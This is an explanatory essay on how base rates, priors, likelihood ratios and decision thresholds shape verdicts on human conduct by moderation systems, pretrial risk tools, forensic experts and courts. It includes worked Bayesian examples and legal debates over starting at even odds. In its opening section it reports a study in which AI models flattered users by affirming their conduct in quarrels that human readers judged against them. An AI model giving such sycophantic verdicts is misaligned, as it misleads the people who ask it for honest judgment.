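# Base rates and prior calibration in AI verdicts on human conduct

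## What a base rate is and how it changes the meaning of a verdict

A base rate is the share of cases in a given population in which some condition is actually present, such as the share of people who have a disease. In judgments of human conduct the condition is fault, and the base rate might be the share of posts on a platform that break its rules, or the share of released defendants who go on to commit a crime. It matters to anyone who judges on imperfect evidence, because the same evidence can support one conclusion where fault is common and another where it is rare. The arithmetic of adjusting for the base rate is old and rarely disputed, but people disagree about whether a judge should make the adjustment when the verdict is about a particular person. That question has become more pressing as software has begun to give such verdicts or advise the people who give them.

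Online platforms produce a great many of these verdicts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at under 1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in three months. Courts produce fewer verdicts, but more is at stake in each. In the United States, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) may flag a defendant awaiting trial as "high risk" for violence, based on 11 weighted items about the person's age, current charge and criminal record. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen report in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (2025) that hundreds of localities in at least 26 states have adopted it. Chatbots give verdicts in private, when a user describes a quarrel and asks who was wrong. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), researchers gave AI models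 posts from a Reddit forum where people submit their own behaviour for judgment. The models affirmed what the writer had done in 51 per cent of the cases where human readers had not.

Each of these verdicts combines evidence about the case with an assumption, often unstated, about how likely fault was before anyone looked at the evidence. There are four competing approaches to that assumption. A judge can use the actual frequency of fault in similar cases, or start at even odds whatever that frequency is. A judge can also start from innocence, as the presumption of innocence suggests, and rely entirely on the evidence to establish fault. Or the judge can leave the starting point to someone else and report only how strongly the evidence points towards fault. Forensic scientists have taken this last approach furthest. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls it the "logically correct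 framework" for interpreting evidence, though Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, asks whether even that practice infringes the presumption of innocence.

### Priors, evidence and errors

The prior is the probability of fault that a judge assumes before looking at the evidence in a case. The judge may or may not set it equal to the base rate, which is a fact about a population rather than an assumption about one case. Base rates of violent rearrest before trial ranged from 4.2 per cent of released defendants in Thurston County, Washington, to 8.3 per cent in nearby Pierce County, according to *PSA Research*, a digest of studies from the US initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. Priors can differ far more than that. In Queen Mary University of London's *The fallacy of reasoning about evidence in Court*, the computer scientist Norman Fenton contrasts a police officer who has just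 charged a suspect, and might put the probability of guilt at 0.9, with an outsider for whom the suspect is one of 10 million people who could have done it.

The likelihood ratio measures how far evidence moves the prior. It is the probability of the evidence if the person is at fault, divided by its probability if they are not. Suppose an offender left blood of a type that one person in ten has, and the suspect has that type. A guilty suspect would certainly match, and an innocent one would match with a probability of 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The posterior is the probability of fault after taking the evidence into account. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, work through this case for a suspect whose guilt looked 20 per cent probable before the blood test. The posterior is 71 per cent.

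A system that gives many verdicts makes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of people not at fault whom it judges at fault. If a drug test comes back positive for 5 of every 100 people who took nothing, its false positive rate is 5 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of people at fault whom the system clears. The 51 per cent in the quarrel cases is a false negative rate, if one accepts the forum's view of who was wrong. It does not measure how often the models would blame a blameless person, because the researchers picked only cases that the human readers had decided against the writer.

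Precision is the share of adverse verdicts that are correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Readers easily confuse precision with the false positive rate, but the two can differ widely. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that wrong removals made up less than 0.1 per cent of everything posted and about a tenth of everything removed. Both figures are for the same mistakes, divided by different totals. Meta's own explanation of the measure, *Precision* (2025), contains a wording error in its numerical example, which describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removals as "incorrectly identified as violating", where the sense requires "correctly".

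A system that attaches probabilities to its verdicts is calibrated if x per cent of the cases to which it gives an x per cent probability of fault really involve fault. The PSA gives scores from 1 to 6 for new criminal activity, and its users learn from past data what each score has meant. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports that, in the data behind the tool, police rearrested 55 per cent of people with the top score before their trial. In Cook County, Illinois, prosecutors charged only 24 per cent of top scorers with a new offence. Part of that difference may come from counting arrests in one place and charges in the other. Still, a Chicago judge who took the top score to mean a better than even chance of a new offence would have badly overestimated the risk.

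### The same flag at two base rates

Bayes' rule ties these quantities together. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of fault divided by the probability of no fault, so that a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Prakken (2021), in *Recognising and Avoiding Fallacies in Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, gives the rule in this form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

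A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. In the blood-type case, the odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the probability is 2.5/3.5, the 71 per cent above.

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent cases. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. If 1 per cent of 100,000 cases involve fault, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 cases with fault and 4,950 of the 99,000 without. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, a precision of about 15 per cent. The odds form gives the same result. Prior odds of 1/99 multiplied by 18 give posterior odds of 0.182, which is a probability of 0.182/1.182, or 0.154.

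If the same detector is run on 100,000 cases, half of which involve fault, it flags 45,000 correctly and 2,500 wrongly. Its precision is now about 95 per cent, although the detector has not changed.

| Share of cases at fault | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 100 | 15.4% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 66.7% |
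| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 94.7% |

A flag is more likely right than wrong only when more than 5 per cent of cases involve fault. For a flag to be as reliable at a base rate of 1 per cent as at 50 per cent, the detector would have to flag about one innocent case in 2,000 instead of one in 20. Overall accuracy is misleading here because, at a base rate of 1 per cent, the detector gets 95 per cent of cases right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99 per cent right without catching anyone at fault.

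The calculation assumes that the two error rates stay the same across populations, but the error rates of real tools often vary. Zottola and colleagues give local differences in failure rates, record-keeping and law as reasons to test the PSA again in each jurisdiction that adopts it.

The four answers give different results for a single flag from this detector. A moderator who uses the real frequency of 1 per cent concludes that the post probably broke no rule. A moderator who starts at even odds is 95 per cent sure that it did. For a moderator who starts from innocence, the result depends on the prior used to represent innocence. A prior of one in 1,000 gives less than 2 per cent, and a prior of exactly zero stays at zero because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A moderator who reports only the strength of the evidence gives the likelihood ratio, 18. Whether any of these probabilities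 justifies removing the post also depends on the threshold, the probability above which the system gives an adverse verdict, and the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The choice of prior can still matter after strong evidence. Fenton argues that when evidence clearly favours one side, two people who apply Bayes' rule must end up closer together than they began. That is true in the long run but can be false at any particular step. His police officer starts at 90 per cent and his outsider at one in 10 million. If both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the officer moves to 99.99 per cent and the outsider to about one in 10,000, so the gap between them widens. Bringing the outsider to 99.9 per cent would take a likelihood ratio of about 10 billion. A system that judges a single post, or one side's account of a quarrel, has nowhere near that much evidence,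 so its prior still matters.

### Base-rate neglect and the prosecutor's fallacy

People often ignore the base rate, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. In the best-known demonstration, from 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If the test misses nobody, the answer is about 2 per cent, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* that 11 of the 60 gave that answer. Almost half said 95 per cent, and the average answer was 56 per cent.

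This may not show a fixed defect of the mind. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe a later experiment that put the same problem in counts of people ("50 out of every 1000") and got 72 per cent correct answers. They also note that people sometimes make the opposite mistake and answer with the base rate alone. The content of a problem matters as well as its format. Tversky and Kahneman told people about a hit-and-run by a taxi in a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent Blue. A witness who is right 80 per cent of the time said the cab was Blue. The probability that it was Blue is 41 per cent, but the typical answer was 80. When they changed the story so that the two fleets were of equal size but Green cabs caused 85 per cent of accidents, the median answer fell to 60. The base rate should have affected the answer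 equally in both versions, but people gave it more weight when it seemed to explain something about the drivers.

Language models may not share the weakness in the same form. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, a problem about a man and a woman at a hospital. One was a doctor and the other a nurse, and one of them had recently performed surgery. Both models came close to the answer that Bayes' rule gives, about as close as people do. But the problem was a weak test of the prior, because in at least 99 per cent of trials the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the evidence outweighs any prior. When Vitali and Banaji then described a person who had reasoned from base rates in this way, the models condemned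 that person more strongly than human participants had.

The prosecutor's fallacy is closely related to base-rate neglect. People who commit it mistake the probability of the evidence if the person is innocent for the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence. Thompson and Schumann heard it from an experienced prosecutor, who reasoned that a match on a blood type found in 10 per cent of people makes the defendant 90 per cent likely to be guilty. They gave the counterexample of a man who owns a briefcase. Even if every lawyer owns one and only a tenth of the population does, he is probably not a lawyer, because there are so few lawyers. They then gave 144 students a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's mask. When the expert testified that an innocent person had only a 2 per cent chance of matching, 22.2 per cent of the students put the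 probability of guilt at exactly 98 per cent. The share was 4.2 per cent when the expert said instead that 2 per cent of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

The fallacy has figured in real convictions. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that two unexplained natural deaths in such a family would occur once in 73 million. Dawid (2004), in *Statistics and the Law*, objects that the two deaths were not independent and that the court never asked how rare double murder is. Combining official statistics in the paediatrician's crude way gives a rate of about one in 2 billion for double murder. Since two babies had died, the court needed to compare the probabilities of these two rare explanations. On these figures, the probability of guilt before any medical evidence was about 3.5 per cent. Dawid regards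 both the 73 million and 2 billion figures as highly suspect and uses them only to show the form of the argument. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because of newly disclosed medical evidence.

Reporting only the strength of the evidence does not protect against the error. In a 2014 Dutch case cited by Prakken, a medical expert testified that a child's injuries were "very much more probable" if someone had caused them than if they came from an accident or illness. The court concluded directly from this that the child must have suffered a serious assault. Prakken allows that the rest of the evidence may have justified that conclusion, but the court gave no sign of knowing that it needed a prior.

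### Past acts and forecasts

A verdict on whether Sally Clark killed her sons concerns a past act. The fact is settled, and further evidence can in principle remove the judge's uncertainty about it. The same is true of a flagged post or a quarrel, even where people disagree about what the rule means. A PSA score concerns something that has not happened, so there is no evidence yet about the event itself. The score is based on how a group of people with records similar to the defendant's has behaved. Such a forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the base rate of the chosen group. COMPAS, another American risk score and the subject of a long dispute about race, is the same kind of forecast.

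The base rate also changes what it means for a verdict to be wrong. APPR reports that in Harris County, Texas, 10.2 per cent of people with the PSA's violence flag were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with 3.6 per cent of people without it. About nine in ten flagged people therefore had no such arrest. That doesn't make the flag wrong if it means only that a small risk is about three times as high, but it would be wrong about most of these people if it meant "this person is violent", which is how a verdict on a past act would read.

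Forecasts are also harder to check, because the decision that follows can prevent the outcome. Zottola and colleagues began with 20,326 cases in Pennington County and could use 4,570. Those they left out included 118 defendants whom the court had held without bail, and who had no opportunity to miss a hearing or commit a new offence in the community. The measured base rate therefore covers only people whom somebody had already thought safe enough to release. It also varies from place to place. In the data behind the PSA, 7 per cent of people with the highest score for violence had a violent rearrest before trial. The Appeal found that the figure was under 1 per cent for people with the violence flag in Cook County. At that rate, a judge there who detained 100 people because of the flag alone would have prevented at most one violent rearrest.

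## Three different things called a balanced prior

People who want a system to judge conduct from a "balanced" starting point may mean any of three things. Some mean balanced data, where developers train the system on as many cases with fault as without. Others mean even odds, where the system treats fault as exactly as likely as not before it sees the evidence in a case. Others mean a balanced threshold, a rule for when to give an adverse verdict, chosen so that false accusations and missed violations match in some respect. A developer can make each of these choices separately, for instance by training on balanced data, correcting the scores to the real frequency of fault, and then requiring near certainty before anyone is punished.

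Disputes often confuse these meanings. In American civil courts the usual standard of proof, the preponderance of the evidence, requires fault to be more likely than not. This is a threshold of one half, which is easy to mistake for a prior of one half. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, separates the two by asking how strong the evidence must be to meet the standard. If innocent acts are twice as common as harmful ones, the likelihood ratio must exceed 2. If the two are equally common, any evidence that favours fault is enough. If harmful acts are twice as common, even evidence that slightly favours innocence can be enough. In machine learning the confusion is harder to spot, because adding examples of the rare class changes a system's scores and its verdicts at the same time.

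### Why developers balance their training data

When a learning method maximises accuracy, detecting rare faults improves its result very little. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) describes how C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, often prunes the whole tree to a single node when one class is rare, so that every case is put in the common class. Developers therefore delete some of the common cases (undersampling), duplicate the rare ones (oversampling), or generate artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. The best-known method of the last kind is SMOTE, introduced in a 2002 paper that more than 34,000 works have cited, according to the survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026).

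Labels cost money, and a developer who can afford only a fixed number may learn more from an even mix of guilty and innocent cases than from 99 innocent cases for each guilty one. A researcher who had tested this reported in the newsletter KDnuggets (2001) that a ratio near 1:1 generally gave the best ranking of cases, but only when the size of the dataset is fixed, and that in theory it is better to use all the data. Elkan adds that someone who does not yet know how common fault will be can reasonably train on equal numbers and adjust later.

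Balancing the training classes makes a model's probabilities less accurate if nobody adjusts them afterwards. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, first on the original data and then with the classes balanced 1:1 in three ways. They tested every model on data with the natural frequency of illness. Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients, and any change was usually slightly for the worse. The predicted probabilities became much less accurate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, which 4 per cent of the sample had, undersampling left the ranking unchanged but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184.

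The main reason so many papers report that balancing helps is that they measure verdicts at a fixed cut-off of one half. Much of the apparent improvement in detection is the effect of a lower threshold. In the SMOTE survey's benchmark of 110 datasets and six learning methods, SMOTE beat untouched data in 83.5 per cent of comparisons on a measure that rewards catching both classes at that cut-off, but in only 49.7 per cent on ranking. With the stronger learning methods, leaving the data alone and moving the cut-off did better than SMOTE even on the first measure. However, the survey also cites a large 2019 comparison in which oversampling improved ranking for four simpler learning methods.

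Most of this evidence comes from medical data, but resampling is also used for other kinds of verdicts on people. The survey covered 300 randomly chosen applied papers, 289 of which actually applied resampling. In 137 of these, the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a borrower, a student or a patient. Of the 110 applications whose full text could be examined, two checked calibration. In 46, the test data had also been resampled, so the published scores apply to conditions where the rare outcome is common. This inflates precision in particular. The detector in the previous section would have 95 per cent precision on a balanced test, compared with 15 per cent where fault is rare.

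### Correcting a score for the real frequency of fault

The remedy is an application of Bayes' rule. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, call the formula well known, and Elkan derived it independently of any particular learning method. In odds it reads:

**corrected odds = score odds × (real prior odds ÷ training prior odds)**

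Suppose a system trained on equal numbers of fault and no-fault cases gives a case a score of 0.9. The odds are 0.9/0.1, or 9. The training prior odds are 1, and if 1 per cent of real cases involve fault, the real prior odds are 1/99. Multiplying 9 by the ratio of the real to the training prior odds gives corrected odds of 9/99, or 0.091. This is a probability of about 0.083, so roughly one in twelve cases with that score involves fault. The correction doesn't change how the system ranks cases.

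The diabetes model offers a rough check on the formula. Balancing a population in which 4 per cent are ill multiplies the prior odds by 24, so the scores should overstate the odds of illness by a factor of about 24. The calibration intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report imply that undersampling inflated the odds about 25 times. SMOTE inflated them only about five times, although it also made the classes equal, so dividing its odds by 24 would have made them far too low.

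The difference comes from an assumption in the formula. Saerens and colleagues require that the evidence within each class look the same in training as in use, so that only the proportions of the classes change. Deleting innocent cases at random meets this condition, but SMOTE does not, because its artificial cases generally don't follow the distribution of the real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, therefore advises developers to recalibrate on real data after resampling whenever decisions depend on the probabilities. The assumption can also fail without artificial data. If a platform's examples of abuse are all posts that users reported, they may be more blatant than the abuse the system will meet, and adjusting the prior will not correct that difference.

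The formula also requires the real frequency, which may be unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled new cases. Their procedure corrects the scores using a guess at the frequency, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing much. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on 500 cases of each class. When 10 per cent of the test cases belonged to the target class, the uncorrected network classified 90.1 per cent correctly. Correcting with the true frequency raised this to 94.0 per cent, and correcting with the estimated frequency raised it to 93.6 per cent. The estimate was 14.7 per cent, nearly one and a half times the true figure. That error lowered accuracy only slightly here, but the experiment did not test frequencies below 10 per cent, and many kinds of misconduct are much rarer.

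### From a probability to a verdict

A correct probability still does not settle what to do. Suppose the probability of fault, after all the evidence, is p. An adverse verdict will be a false accusation with probability 1 − p, and a favourable one will be a miss with probability p. The adverse verdict has the lower expected cost when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false accusation). Dividing both sides gives the rule:

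**give an adverse verdict when posterior odds > cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of a miss**

Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, state the same rule for a criminal court, as one way to read "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of one half. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. How bad a mistake is here means how much worse it is than the correct verdict on the same person.

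Elkan's example of card fraud shows how much the threshold can vary from case to case. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2 per cent. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4 per cent, and a $20 payment once it passes about 34 per cent. This means the bank can refuse a large payment as a precaution even when the customer is probably honest.

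A balanced threshold ignores this calculation, and it is often unclear what the threshold balances. If we move the earlier detector's cut-off until it wrongly flags 7 per cent of innocent cases and misses 7 per cent of violations, the error rates match. But among 100,000 cases with 1 per cent at fault, the detector now flags 6,930 innocent people and misses 70 offenders. To equalise those numbers, its false positive rate would have to be 99 times smaller than its false negative rate. Equal rates are defensible for someone who has no idea how common fault is. Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which guards against whichever frequency of fault would do the most damage. When both mistakes are equally bad, this means equalising the two error rates. It is a poor choice for a judge who already knows that fault is rare.

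### What judging at even odds implies

A judge who starts at even odds has prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. With a threshold of one half, the judge gives an adverse verdict whenever the evidence favours fault at all. If 1 per cent of people are really at fault, a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the true odds at 1/99, so the judge finds against everyone whose real chance of being at fault is above 1 per cent. By the cost rule, that is right only if a false accusation is 1/99 as bad as a miss, which would make accusing 98 innocent people better than letting one offender go.

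Training on balanced data with the usual cut-off of one half has the same effect. Elkan proved that changing the number of innocent examples in training is equivalent to moving the threshold. Cutting them from 99 per offender to one is equivalent to flagging anyone whose probability of guilt, at the real base rate, is above 1 per cent. A developer can therefore treat a missed offender as 99 times as bad as a false accusation without having considered it.

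| Share really at fault | Harm of a false accusation relative to a miss, implied by even odds and a threshold of one half | Likelihood ratio needed if the two are equally bad | Likelihood ratio needed if a false accusation is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 999 | 9,990 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 99 | 990 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 9 | 90 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Starting at even odds, as the American judge Richard Posner has recommended for trials, leads to reckless accusations only when combined with too low a threshold for accusing someone. If the base rate is 1 per cent, a judge who starts at even odds and demands 99 per cent certainty gives the same verdicts as one who starts at 1 per cent and demands 50, since both require a likelihood ratio above 99. But 99 per cent is a higher threshold than most people would think of setting. At the same base rate, a judge who starts at even odds and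 demands 90 per cent certainty treats a false accusation as only 1/11 as bad as a miss. The probability that the even-odds judge reports is also wrong whatever the threshold, which matters if anyone else relies on it.

### Reasons to depart from the real frequency

The argument so far assumes that the purpose of a verdict is to sort existing cases at the lowest cost. Kaplow accepts that for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a driver or approving a drug. There the evidence must satisfy:

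**likelihood ratio > prior odds against harm × (loss from a wrong ban ÷ gain from a right one)**

This is the cost rule with the base rate moved to the other side of the inequality. Kaplow's examples show that the consequences can outweigh the probabilities. An activity may be 80 per cent likely to be harmful at the outset, and the evidence may favour harm by a further factor of 10. If the loss from a wrong ban is 100 times the gain from a right one, the evidence would have to favour harm by a factor of 25 to justify a ban, so the activity should go ahead.

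Verdicts on past acts are different because people know that verdicts are coming. A rule that convicts on weaker evidence deters some harmful acts and frightens some people out of harmless ones, an effect lawyers call chilling. Kaplow asks what happens if a court lowers its standard slightly. The added deterrence is proportional to the probability that a harmful act produces evidence of that strength, and the added chilling to the probability that a harmless act does. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, so the court should convict when:

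**likelihood ratio > (acts chilled × loss per chilled act) ÷ (acts deterred × gain per deterred act)**

Here the acts chilled and deterred are the numbers of each kind that people would give up if the risk of punishment rose by the same small amount for both. The base rate no longer appears. Suppose that one extra percentage point of risk of removal, applied to lawful and abusive posts alike, would discourage three lawful posts for every abusive one, and that losing a lawful post did half the harm of an abusive post. The right cut-off would be a likelihood ratio of 1.5, whether abuse made up 1 per cent of posts or 30. Kaplow notes that if chilling does not matter, and wrongful punishment is bad only because it weakens the incentive to behave, the best rule is to punish whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. A judge who starts at even odds with a threshold of one half would reach the same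 verdicts, and this is the best argument I know of for that practice.

That defence is narrow. Kaplow's model leaves out the harm that a sanction does to the person punished. If that harm counts, so does the number of innocent people a lower standard would catch, which depends on how many innocent people are judged. Base rates also matter in Kaplow's treatment of preliminary decisions, such as whether to continue an investigation, because continuing uses resources in every case, whether the act was harmful or harmless. Flagging a post only for human review is a decision of this kind. The model also requires figures for the acts deterred and chilled, which are hard to measure.

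Kaplow's further objection to tying verdicts to the real frequency is that the frequency depends partly on the rule. If a court raises its standard, fewer people avoid harmless acts for fear of punishment, and more of those acts come before the court. The probability that a borderline case is harmful may then fall instead of rising, so a judge who adjusts the standard to reach a fixed posterior probability also shifts that probability. The objection matters little for a pretrial risk score, which concerns future conduct. It matters more for removing a post, which both stops the harm the post is doing and warns other writers. Kaplow says the two analyses have to be combined in such mixed cases.

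Rights give another reason to depart from the real frequency. Someone may hold that an innocent person should face no more than a fixed risk of wrongful accusation, however other people behave. This sets a ceiling on the false positive rate that doesn't depend on the base rate. But people could also reasonably claim a right not to be punished unless they probably did something wrong, and whether they probably did depends on the base rate. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, about 85 per cent of the people whom the earlier detector accuses are innocent when 1 per cent are at fault. It may also matter who bears the mistakes. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) discusses the claim that a single risk threshold for parole treats everyone alike, and notes that it assumes every future reoffender would do the same expected harm if released.

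These considerations are reasons to raise or lower the threshold. They don't make a person more or less likely to be at fault, so a judge who puts them into the prior will report an inaccurate probability.

### Reporting only the strength of the evidence

A scientist who wants no part in these choices can leave them to someone else. Brümmer and Swart, who work on identifying speakers from recordings, split the posterior odds into the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, and then move the prior to the other side of the court's rule:

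**likelihood ratio > prior odds against guilt × (cost of a false conviction ÷ cost of a false acquittal)**

The expert supplies the left side, and the court supplies the right side. An analyst who compares voices has no special knowledge of how suspicious the defendant was beforehand or how bad a wrongful conviction would be. European forensic guidance, as quoted by NIST, the US standards institute, likewise tells practitioners to assess the value of their findings and not to give an opinion on the competing accounts. The international standard, ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), is less strict. It covers interpretation in every forensic discipline, and ISO lists both categorical opinions and likelihood ratios among the types of opinion an expert may give.

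Some AI systems already work this way. Speaker verification software decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) explains that the field prefers likelihood ratios because priors vary so widely between training and use. A bank whose callers are nearly all genuine and an investigator with a long list of suspects can use the same system with their own priors. But nobody can state the system's error rate in advance because, as *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier* (2021) points out, it depends on the user's prior as well as on the software.

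Balanced training data are useful here because they make the training prior odds 1, so the odds of a well-calibrated score equal the likelihood ratio. A score of 0.9 then means the evidence is nine times as probable if the person is at fault as if they are not. It is a mistake to read that score as the probability of fault. For any other training mixture, dividing the score's odds by the training prior odds gives the likelihood ratio.

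A likelihood ratio can itself be wrong. When Brümmer and Swart estimated ratios from recordings of only three speakers, the usual method gave overconfident results. Their own method, which allows for the shortage of data, was more cautious. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* therefore calls for methods that have been calibrated and validated under casework conditions.

The greater danger is that nobody supplies the prior. Suppose a voice comparison yields a likelihood ratio of 250, and the suspect is one of 1,001 people who could have made the call. The prior odds are 1/1,000, so the posterior odds are 0.25 and the probability that the suspect made the call is 20 per cent. Someone who mistakes the 250 for the odds that the suspect made the call will put the probability at 99.6 per cent, because they have assumed even prior odds without noticing. The Dutch court that moved straight from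 "very much more probable" to a finding of assault may have done something similar. Kaplow finds it strange that lawyers object to priors in court while endorsing the more-likely-than-not standard, which no one can apply without them.

In a trial, a judge or jury hears the other evidence and could form a prior from it, but nobody is in a position to do this when an automated system acts on its own output. Whoever picks the system's cut-off therefore picks two things together: a prior and how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. Consider a platform that removes every post with a likelihood ratio above 18. If it regards wrongly removing a post and missing a violation as equally bad, it is acting as though about one post in 19 breaks the rules. If only one in 100 does, it is treating a wrongful removal as less than a fifth as bad as a miss.

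## Should a judge of guilt start at even odds?

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about what prior a court should use, mostly with criminal trials in mind. Richard Posner made the best-known case for even odds in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), when he was chief judge of a federal appeals court. He used Bayes' rule as a model of rational fact-finding and checked the rules of evidence against it. He advised against teaching the rule to juries, which he thought would cause "endless confusion".

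*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) criticises Posner's proposal and reproduces its central passage. Posner argues that a judge's willingness to revise the estimate is no defence against a charge of bias, because any rational person would revise it. Someone who starts 99 per cent sure of guilt and updates correctly will still convict people whom a neutral judge would acquit. The fact-finder should therefore begin at odds of 1 to 1 that the plaintiff or prosecutor has a good case. The standard of proof accounts separately for the greater harm of a wrongful conviction. Judges who put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt" generally choose between 75 and 95 per cent.

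Most of this is hard to dispute, but the step from favouring neither side to giving each a probability of one half is weak. Someone who expects a lottery ticket to lose is not biased against its owner. The step also has large consequences, because at even odds a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to reach a 75 per cent probability of guilt, and 19 is enough to reach 95. The blood type from the earlier example, which one person in ten has, would take an even-odds judge to 91 per cent, so some judges would convict on it alone.

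### Friedman's objections

Richard Friedman, a scholar of evidence law, was also enthusiastic about Bayes' rule but objected to starting at even odds. In *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds* (2000), he called the proposal wrong in principle, indeterminate and contrary to the presumption of innocence.

The objection in principle to starting at even odds is that nobody is completely ignorant. Anyone who understands a claim knows something about the world, and can say before seeing any evidence that it probably did not rain heavily yesterday and that the mountains will probably still be there tomorrow. Starting at even odds discards that knowledge and treats a claim as equally likely to be true or false merely because somebody has made it.

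Treating the possibilities as equally likely gives different starting probabilities depending on how the judge divides them. Suppose money disappears from an office safe, ten people had a key, and exactly one of them took it. A judge who considers only whether the defendant did it or not starts at 50 per cent. A judge who treats the ten keyholders as equally likely thieves starts at 10 per cent. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of guilt, the first judge reaches 98 per cent and the second 85, so under a 90 per cent standard only the first would convict. The two-way split also can't be used consistently. If the police charged each keyholder in turn and the judge started at 50 per cent each time, the expected number of thieves would be five, although only one person took the money.

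Friedman gives two reasons why treating all possibilities equally, as the ten-way split does, fails as a general rule. First, the odds depend on how the possibilities are grouped. Suppose an urn holds red, powder-blue and royal-blue balls in unknown numbers. The odds of drawing red are 1 to 1 if the alternatives are red and blue, but 1 to 2 if the two blues count separately. Second, equal shares can be wrong even when the list of possibilities is a natural one. A pin thrown into the air is more likely to land near the thrower than far away, and a keyholder who was abroad that night is less likely to be the thief than the one who locked up.

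In *State v. Spann*, described in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, an expert testified that blood tests made the defendant 96.55 per cent likely to be a child's father. The calculation started from a prior of 50 per cent, which the expert called "neutral". Cross-examination revealed that the figure would have been the same even if the defendant had provably been out of the country when the child was conceived. The tests had a likelihood ratio of about 28, so the same results would have given 76 per cent from a prior of 10 per cent, and 22 per cent from a prior of 1 per cent.

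### What the presumption of innocence asks for

Friedman's remaining objection assumes that the presumption of innocence bears on the prior, which lawyers dispute. On the most literal reading, a juror must start by giving guilt a probability of zero. In *State v. Skipper* (1994), the Supreme Court of Connecticut pointed out that the probability of guilt would then stay at zero whatever the evidence. It concluded that Bayes' rule works only if the presumption of innocence disappears, and it rejected the rule for criminal trials. But a prior of zero is a poor interpretation of the presumption, because a court that was certain of the defendant's innocence would have no reason to hold a trial.

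In *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan denies that the presumption of innocence concerns belief in innocence. He argues that jurors can't make themselves believe something for which they have no evidence, and that their job is to decide whether the prosecution has proved guilt, not whether the defendant is innocent. A standard federal instruction tells jurors to presume innocence throughout their deliberations until the government has satisfied them of guilt. This makes sense as an instruction about proof, since jurors have seen none at the outset and should not count the fact that the defendant is on trial as evidence of guilt. As an instruction about belief, it would require them to remain convinced of innocence while the evidence mounted and then leap to near-certainty of guilt.

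This explains the courtroom language better than any numerical prior does, but it leaves open how much evidence amounts to proof, which depends on the prior. A trace that matches one person in 1,000 all but proves the case against one of five people locked in a building, but it proves little against someone picked from a city of a million. To decide whether the match is proof, a juror needs some idea of how many other people could have left the trace.

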